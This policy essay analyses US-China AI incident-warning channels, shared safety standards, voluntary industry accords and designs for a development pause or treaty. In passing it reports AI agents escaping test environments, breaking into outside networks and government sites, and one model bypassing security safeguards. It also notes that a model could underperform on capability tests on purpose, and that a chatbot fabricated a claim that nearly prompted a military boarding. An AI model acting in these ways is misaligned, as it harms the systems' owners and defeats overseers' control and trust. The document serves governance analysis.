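On 25 September 2026, the day after Australia disclosed the Medicare breach, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a standing channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither government promised to slow AI development. Before the summit that produced the deal, Trump had said he wanted to leave the subject of advanced AI "exactly where it is", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Governments that reject any limit on AI can still agree to warn each other, because they give up much less by doing so.

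### Why warnings come before limits

Countries have less reason to cheat on an agreement to warn each other about incidents than on a pause. A country that secretly continued development while its rival paused could gain a lasting lead. If it hid an incident instead, it would avoid some embarrassment, and its rival would be no worse off than without an agreement. Sending a warning often helps the sender, too. If an American company's agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would badly want Beijing to know that it was an accident, and would say so without inspectors forcing it to.

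Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar argument in an interview for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Sun says the two countries can have an alert system without first trusting each other, as long as they accept that they share some vulnerabilities.

During the Cold War, agreements on warnings came before limits on weapons. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. They signed their first limits on strategic weapons eight months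 later. But the hotline had existed for nine years by then, so these events hardly show that warnings lead quickly to limits.

Some warnings also reveal sensitive information. A government that reports that a model has escaped from a sealed environment reveals how capable the model is, and perhaps which software flaw it used. Governments are therefore most tempted to keep quiet about the incidents that other countries most need to hear about. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

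Common safety standards slow developers down more than incident warnings do, but less than a pause would. A developer that tests a model properly may release it weeks later than one that doesn't, but it can continue development in the meantime. If a country suspects its rival of skipping tests, it has lost some time and can start skipping them too.

### How an incident channel works

Suppose an agent escapes from an American company's test environment and breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai. Before anyone can send a warning, the two governments need to have agreed on what counts as an incident. If the threshold is too low, the people on duty will get more reports than they can handle. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on what the two countries discussed, cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that counted 306 loss-of-control incidents in July 2026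 alone. Stanford University's AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in all of 2025. AI systems did misbehave more in 2026, but the two organisations probably also count different things, and two governments could easily do the same.

Most of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026 hurt nobody, and a high reporting threshold can leave such incidents out. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A break-in that hurts nobody generally counts only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that points to a greater risk of catastrophe.

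Nuclear regulators rate events on a seven-level severity scale, and the IAEA asks countries to report those at level 2 or above within 24 hours. An AI scale could start from whether the agent left its environment, whether it reached someone else's systems, and whether its developer can still stop it. A foreign government would probably care most about whether the developer can still stop it.

A warning about the Shanghai hospital would normally start with the company, because only the company has the agent's logs. The company has to tell its own government, and an official there has to recognise the message as urgent and pass it to the right office abroad. Any of these handovers can fail, as when OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unnoticed for about 36 hours. Sometimes the victim notices first, as Hugging Face did, so a channel should also let a government ask whether an intruder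 belongs to the other side. The 1971 nuclear agreement covered a similar case by also requiring each country to notify the other if its early-warning systems detected unidentified objects.

National deadlines for reporting incidents differ widely. California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require ordinary network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. These rules cover network security rather than AI misbehaviour as such, but a runaway agent inside a hospital network would trigger them. The Chinese government might therefore learn of such an intrusion days before the US government, without knowing where it came from.

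Both sets of deadlines start when somebody notices the problem. OpenAI took nearly two months to find the Medicare breach in its records and another four weeks to report it, and a deadline could have shortened only the second delay. A sensible channel would let governments send a first alert containing very little, perhaps only that an agent is loose and where it was last seen, and follow it with a fuller account. If they must wait for the full facts, the warning will come too late to contain anything.

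The alert also has to help the hospital without helping an intelligence agency. Network addresses, times, the affected systems and the means of stopping the agent are fairly safe to share. The model's weights are not, and nobody needs them to stop an intrusion. The software flaw that let the agent in is harder to handle. The hospital cannot fix the flaw without knowing about it, but the same flaw probably exists in thousands of other systems, including American ones. Governments could share a patch before they explain the flaw, although a skilled reader can often work out the flaw from the patch.

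The company can then investigate the incident itself or let outsiders in, as OpenAI did for six days after the Hugging Face attack. Aviation has a better arrangement. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may send representatives. After a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in 2022, American investigators joined the Chinese inquiry, and their laboratory in Washington helped to recover the recordings. But Chinese regulators later refused to release their findings, and said in 2025 that doing so could endanger national security and social stability.

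The receiving government might read the intrusion as an attack and the warning as a cover story. It could be right, because a government caught hacking a rival could blame a runaway agent. Logs would help to settle this. It would also help if the sender shut the agent down at a time announced in advance, though a human hacker could also stop at that time. The 1971 agreement required the country whose weapon was involved to make every effort to render it harmless. The rules for an AI channel could similarly require the country whose agent was involved to make every effort to shut it down and cancel its passwords.

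### The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed

The Chinese and American texts each devote about three sentences to AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists it seventh of eight items. The text announces a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, a next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical, but it uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" wherever the Chinese text uses AI, and it sets the next exchange for "by" November rather than in November.

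"Super Intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said both countries had agreed to use it for the dialogue, yet the Chinese text doesn't. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but a channel for "SI incidents" could leave room for a dispute about whether it covers an ordinary chatbot.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made a more specific proposal when he met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. He suggested greater transparency and a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent spoke of a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and of the need to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

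Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the public statements left out who would staff the channel, which incidents to report, and what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists EconoTimes cites, warns that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The two governments also haven't published a deadline, a list of what an alert must contain, or a procedure for investigating.

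Huxiu adds that the two sides had not settled who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security, or whether one side can set the threshold alone. Beijing insists on equal treatment and does not want Washington to control the definition. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the work on the American side, while no Chinese office had clearly taken charge of the line. It is unusual for a treasury to run an emergency line. The arrangement makes sense as long as the dialogue depends on the trade talks, which Bessent and He also run, but the line will need staff with technical knowledge.

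The most detailed Chinese proposal came from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on what the November talks should cover, proposes that the two countries first agree on what a major risk is and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the specifics would have to wait for November. The call for consequences goes further than anything Bessent has described in public. The proposal doesn't commit the Chinese government, but an account of this kind is unlikely to publish ideas that Beijing would reject outright.

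A near miss in the spring shows why the definition matters. According to CNN, as retold by Huxiu, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Huxiu treats the incident as the direct cause of the channel because CNN published the story two days before the New York talks. But neither government has linked the two, and Trump and Xi had already discussed an AI dialogue in May.

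In that case, a chatbot made something up and people believed it, which happens every day with smaller consequences. No AI system escaped anyone's control, so a definition of an incident based on loss of control would exclude it, while one based on the risk of conflict would put it near the top. The two armed forces might instead handle such a case. They have separately promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, as ABC News reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Officials should not have to work out during a crisis which of the two lines to use.

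Earlier hotlines have a poor record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take the American defence secretary's call. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism is easily within reach and that the question is whether anyone will use it effectively. Regular drills and low-level test messages would help, because officials are more likely to answer a line they use every week.

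The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so its report is weak evidence of a new commitment, and the phrase "minimum guardrails" doesn't define any threshold or duty. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

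It is also uncertain whether officials held the promised dialogue as a separate meeting. IANS had interpreted the September text as referring to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. On 24 November, five days after that meeting, a caption in Gilad Abiri's opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still listed the next round for November. Abiri proposes that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system.

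### What shared standards could require

Testing before release is the obvious place to start, because both governments have already mentioned AI risks and Bessent expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models". The American agenda also included keeping humans in charge of important decisions. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that none of this commits either government to slowing AI development.

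A standard of this kind would have missed the worst incidents of 2026. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal to OpenAI. A model can do damage from the day its developer connects it to tools, although release is a convenient moment for a rule because everybody can see it. A better standard would also cover the test environment and the use of new models inside the company. During tests, it might require developers to cut the model off from the live internet and monitor its actions, with somebody on duty who has the authority to stop it.

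The security of model weights is harder to agree on. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of protection, the highest of which should withstand the best-resourced state hackers. The United States and China would both like to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. But each country's intelligence service would also benefit if the other's weights were poorly protected, so neither country has much reason to help its rival reach the highest level. They could more easily agree on a minimum standard that keeps out criminals.

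Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so nobody can guard them. A common standard would have to specify which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish. The Chinese government could see such a limit as an American attempt to shut down a successful Chinese business model, particularly after three US agencies in September accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China called the accusation groundless.

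Outside auditors check whether a company keeps to a standard. An auditor who visits once a year reads documents, interviews staff and tests the models the company provides. Annual visits work well enough for a factory, which changes little from month to month, but a frontier laboratory might train, use and replace an internal model between two visits.

The proposed remedy is embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's September plan. They would stay for months or years, so they could read the logs of internal agents, see test results before anyone edits them, and notice if the company quietly dropped a safety experiment. The American nuclear regulator similarly always keeps its own inspectors at power plants, but rotates each one out after at most seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff.

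Permanent access doesn't guarantee that evaluators will spot a problem. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6 billion on derivatives trades made in London, although one American banking regulator alone had about 65 examiners working at the bank. A US Senate investigation found that the bank had left the portfolio out of reports to its regulator, and that the regulator had failed to follow up on warning signs. An evaluator who depends on an AI company for access, computing power and perhaps a salary is in a weaker position than those examiners were. For the arrangement to be useful, evaluators would need the right to choose what they examine and to report serious findings to a government without the company's permission.

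Amodei's proposal starts with companies in democratic countries, and it is hard to see it extending to China in the same form. No American government would let a Chinese evaluator read Anthropic's logs, because an evaluator with enough access to find a safety problem could also learn how the company trains its models. Each country could instead embed its own evaluators in its own companies and share their conclusions with the other. Each would then have to take the other's conclusions on trust. That may be enough for a testing standard, but it would be far too weak for a pause, where each country would want inspectors it has reason to believe.

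Standards also have to attach a consequence to a bad test result. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. American and Chinese developers have already accepted the principle of stopping. However, each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether it has crossed them, as OpenAI does with its "critical" level. A shared standard could at least fix the tests in advance and let somebody outside the company read the results.

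### Whom the current proposals bind

Three initiatives from autumn 2026 and one older treaty proposal contain different parts of this list.

| Initiative | Whom it binds | What they must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Six American companies, voluntarily | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December | Auditors hired by the companies, and company boards |
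| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies, voluntarily | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | No common risk limit or deadline to check against |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | Nobody yet | Agree on a global framework within a year | Independent oversight, still to be designed |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in 2025 | Countries that join | Audit development above a training threshold, and pause it if the risk is unacceptable | A network of national AI safety institutes |

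Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord with Trump at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) adds that the signatories left open the possibility of making it law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

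Of the three initiatives from the autumn, only the Accord has near-term deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies must have their safety teams and auditors in place by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they should audit against, though the gap is small and early auditors might even improve the standards. But if the companies write the standards and also choose and pay the auditors, a clean audit will reassure few people outside the industry and nobody in the Chinese government.

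Unlike the Accord, the Paris Call crosses national borders. Its signatories include six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The promise to share alerts is the most useful part. Two of the main American laboratories have now told foreign governments that they will warn of serious incidents, a practice Australia would have welcomed in August. However, the words "where appropriate" let each company decide when outside testing applies.

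On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further, calling for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN has one advantage over the Accord and the Paris Call, since China and the United States are both members. But it is slow and has no draft treaty on AI oversight ready.

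Scholefield, Martin and Barten outlined such a text, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in the 2025 review already cited. Developers could work freely below an agreed training threshold. Above it, they would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" because countries would sign it while development continues and stop only if the evidence justified it. A government that doubts the danger might sign because it would expect never to have to stop.

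The same feature makes the treaty fragile. The institutes would have to declare a risk unacceptable when a member country's most valuable model was at stake, and that country would press its own institute to disagree. China was not a founding member of the international network of safety institutes that governments set up in 2024. The audits also rely on a training threshold, which has the weaknesses of any fixed limit on compute. Even so, the treaty is the only one of the four proposals that specifies both which body could order a halt and on what grounds.

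### Safety research that rivals can share

A common standard needs common methods, and sharing methods with a rival is risky. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks in each field of research. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information such as how a company trains its models, or give one side a chance to do harm, for example by slipping a hidden weakness into shared software.

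They conclude that two kinds of research may be suitable for cooperation between rivals. One is research on verification, meaning ways to check that the other side is keeping an agreement. The other is research on shared protocols, which are agreed procedures for tasks such as reporting an incident or running a test. Publishing a protocol gives a rival hardly any help in building a stronger model. Verification research has to be shared to be useful, because each side will trust a checking device's results only if it understands the device.

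Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. A thorough test of whether a model can help to make a biological weapon contains questions that would interest someone who wants to make one. Sharing the test would also show the other side which abilities a government is worried about. Countries could keep the questions secret but compare how they run the tests, including how they stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

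Research on making models obey their instructions causes the most disagreement. It is central to AI safety, but the best-known technique, training models on people's ratings of their answers, also turned erratic text generators into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. Similarly, a method that stops agents from cheating on tasks would make them both safer and more useful to an army. Sharing such a method makes sense for a government only if it fears accidents in its rival's laboratories more than it fears the rival's success.

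The United States faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s American engineers developed electronic locks that prevented anyone from arming a warhead without a code. In 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea in public, partly because he hoped the Soviet Union would adopt it. The locks did not increase a bomb's explosive power, and Americans were safer if no Soviet officer could start a war alone. Sharing AI safety methods is somewhat harder, because few of them are so separate from performance.

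A description of the grading faults that OpenAI corrected after the Hugging Face attack, and of how the agents got out, would help a Chinese laboratory avoid the same accident but do very little to help it catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests in EconoTimes that cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges of this type, which would not reveal sensitive details, but warns that distrust could hinder even those.

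The two countries are also close enough in AI capability for both to have something to offer. Huxiu cites the 2026 AI Index, which puts the best American model 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking based on head-to-head comparisons. With that gap, users would prefer the American model about 55% of the time. The ranking measures what people like in a chatbot and may understate the American lead in long, difficult tasks. But if Chinese laboratories are anywhere near the frontier, their agents will start to escape human control too, and the US government will want to know when they do.

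### Do voluntary standards delay binding ones?

Critics of the Accord and the Paris Call suspect that companies accept weak promises to avoid strong laws. Experiments suggest this can work. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about modest voluntary programmes by polluting companies, and all three groups became less supportive of strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, and the Accord, with six leading American companies signed up, comes close to that. However, the experiments measured opinions about pollution, and a new incident can change opinions about AI within a week.

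Defenders reply that governments often turn voluntary rules into binding ones. The IAEA's voluntary guidelines gave diplomats much of what they needed after Chernobyl. In AI, Anthropic and other companies began publishing safety policies voluntarily in 2023, and California's 2025 law then required large frontier developers to publish them. Legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

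The experience of two American industries suggests that self-regulation improves safety when poor performers face consequences. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that its members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members. The programme could not punish members who did nothing, so poor performers could join just to improve their reputation. The institute that nuclear operators founded after Three Mile Island was also private, but its inspectors graded every plant, its leaders confronted chief executives with the results in front of their peers, and poor grades raised a plant's insurance costs. It also had the backing of a federal regulator that could shut down reactors.

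The Accord currently looks more like Responsible Care. Its signatories call it morally binding, but a company that misses a deadline risks little more than bad press and the president's displeasure, which does matter to firms that depend on export licences and government contracts. The January standards could move it closer to the nuclear model if they let auditors publish their grades and report serious failures to a regulator. They would also need to be specific enough for a legislature to copy. Unlike a promise to maintain "appropriate" controls, a rule that developers must report an escaped agent within 24 hours could go almost unchanged into a statute, or into the US-China channel's rulebook, which is still empty.

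## How a development pause is designed

The effect of a pause depends largely on which work developers stop, because a frontier laboratory can often make up in one area for what it gives up in another. OpenAI and Anthropic held back training in the autumn of 2026. By one estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay will put off the arrival of dangerous AI by two or three days.

### What stops, what starts it and what ends it

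The obvious step to pause is pre-training, the long run that produces a new model. It needs more chips in one place than any other step, so a pause on it is fairly easy to define and check. But developers could still refine their existing models during the pause. They could also test better algorithms in thousands of small experiments and save the results until the pause ends, so the first large run afterwards would use better methods than the run that the pause prevented.

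A wider pause would include post-training. Inspectors would then have to tell training apart from ordinary use, which is difficult because the chips that serve customers can also produce training data. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the summer of 2026, suggests a simple rule for a short pause, under which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. They would keep earning money but have no chips left for training. The rule would still let them stockpile data for later, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

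Research is harder to stop than training, because a researcher can have a valuable idea without using any chips. A government could instead restrict the use of AI in AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this research. If AI contributes little to research, as the sceptics think, the rule would barely affect the companies. If AI is about to speed up research enormously, the rule would slow them most when progress would otherwise be fastest. People on both sides of the debate about recursive self-improvement could therefore accept the rule, but someone would have to check what each model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research.

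A pause can start immediately, when AI reaches some level of ability, or when an appointed body judges the risk too high. The AI Futures Project would start slowing development sharply no later than a milestone it calls Automated Coder, when companies would sooner fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. It admits that waiting for any milestone is dangerous, because by the time everybody agrees that AI has reached it, AI may have passed more dangerous ones. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the tests for a milestone. The group thinks auditors could usually catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumps.

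Negotiators also have to decide how the pause will end. A fixed date is easy to write down, but everyone can prepare for it, and the problem may still be unsolved when it comes. If the pause ends on a condition, such as proof that developers can control their systems, somebody has to judge whether they have met it. Governments that dislike the pause will want an easy test, while those that fear AI may want one that nobody can pass.

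### The MIRI treaty

The most complete draft agreement for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop everyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do so safely. They think this could take decades. Their draft sorts training runs by size.

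| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval; inspectors monitor the run and check that it uses only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The treaty would ban training runs starting at about a hundredth of the size of the largest runs of 2025. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The parties could change the numbers later.

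Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of capacity, they perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, five years to reach 10²⁴ and nearly 500 years to match a frontier run of 2025. The chip limit is therefore a good safeguard for the ban, but it does little to enforce the monitoring rule, which the owner of a legal cluster could break within weeks. The limit would also be less effective if someone linked many small clusters together.

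The most controversial part is a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way to avoid it. They estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two and a half years at that rate, one chip could do what 16 do today, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, cut the necessary compute to about a seventh on its own.

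The treaty would exempt research on narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but that boundary may be hard to maintain. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, and an official applying the exemption then could reasonably have approved it. Scher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that only thousands or tens of thousands of people, by their estimate, have the skills for frontier research. Governments have restricted research on nuclear and chemical weapons before, but those fields have never had as many civilian uses as AI.

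The United States and China would lead the coalition and make up its first Executive Council, which other powerful states could join. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. The coalition would therefore try to bring in nearly every country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and would impose sanctions if those offers failed. The treaty also provides for escalating measures against violators.

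Companies could keep running the models they already have. The restrictions would end once AI safety research had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that its methods would work on superintelligence, and governments had strong controls on misuse. Further development might then happen in a single project that the whole world could monitor. The text leaves open who would have the power to declare that experts agree, which would be very valuable after a ten-year halt.

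Scher and colleagues at MIRI planned for the halt to come before AI could do much of the work of AI research. After that point, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. The assumption that a halt would come early enough has become less plausible, since Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026. A treaty signed now would probably need rules on the use of existing models, which would mean more intrusive inspections than MIRI planned.

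### Plan A: slowing down instead of stopping

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a long scenario about what the group thinks should happen, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group doesn't believe people can delay superintelligence forever, only that they can be ready for it.

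Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, calls joint regulation with China the plan's linchpin. In the scenario, several alarms like the one over Mythos Preview convince the US government that it is losing control, while its analysts keep warning that China will carry on if America slows down alone. Development continues under the plan, although Semafor describes it as a temporary pause. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes a slowdown during which the world economy might double every year.

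Plan A would make all AI research public. Each country could then see what the other was doing, and a company would gain little from making its models more capable, since its rivals could read how it had done so. The AI Futures Project suggests a milder version within the United States. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for building better models. Officials would only check that the company had published its safety research, so they would not need to decide whether a project was really about safety.

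In the longer run, the group would prefer to limit risk directly. Outside assessors with the access of an employee would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe in the coming month, and the company would have to stay below a ceiling. The group's example is about 1% a month, which adds up to a risk of roughly 40% for three companies over a year and a half. The group compares this with the 75% it assumes for development at full speed. It admits that the ceiling is enormously high, since the target in American aviation rules is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It thinks the United States could keep the risk to 40% on its own while staying ahead of China. An international deal could set a much lower limit because nobody would have to stay ahead.

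Risk estimates are guesses, and a company that wanted to keep working could find an assessor with a lower one. A compute quota is cruder, but an auditor can measure how much compute a company uses. The AI Futures Project also notes that a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, which it could not easily do with a quota that applied equally to every company.

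MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether more capable AI would help to make AI safe. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when AI systems are good enough to do safety research themselves. MIRI calls relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because systems weak enough to trust may not be able to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it may already be beyond control. The Claude agents that closed 97% of the gap in Anthropic's safety experiment are some evidence for the AI Futures Project's view, but people wrote the scoring rules for them, and nobody has a scoring rule for whether a superintelligence will stay obedient.

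The two groups are closer than this suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that either treaty would be acceptable. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that it is serious, and to resume, slowly, only if negotiations fail.

### The voluntary delays of 2026

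*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted training twice within three months. The first halt followed the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, but the ABC News headline *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) indicates that the pause covered only some training.

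The second halt came in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI later gave a more specific reason: an internal research model had bypassed security safeguards and briefly gained limited internet access. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI worried about what it might do without permission.

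On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that, according to chief executive Dario Amodei, no specific incident prompted the decision. It also reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

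| | What stopped | What continued | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models; release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Service to customers on released models | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of the next model | Research and development; use of existing models | January at the earliest |
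| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research for 14 days | The same research with older models; other uses of the new model | Automatic |

OpenAI's halt was broader but lasted less than a week from the announcement. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company tightened its security and cut frontier training off from the internet before it restarted. OpenAI both set the condition for restarting and judged that it had met it. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. A stricter judge might have extended the halt, though no large company's network is ever free of vulnerabilities.

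Anthropic's delay is longer, but it affects less of the work. Lifland's estimate of two or three days comes from a computer model of AI progress, and he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is so small because the company's staff and AI agents keep improving the methods for the postponed run during the wait, so the run starts later but with better methods. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration. In that case, Lifland's model predicts that the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

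*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. According to Lifland's model, this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. In the model, a rule that slows research causes longer delays than one that postpones a single training run. That ranking is plausible, although the results depend heavily on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

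Amodei defends six weeks as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is very little time in which to solve alignment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, sharply rejects this defence. He had earlier compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading Amodei's new essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

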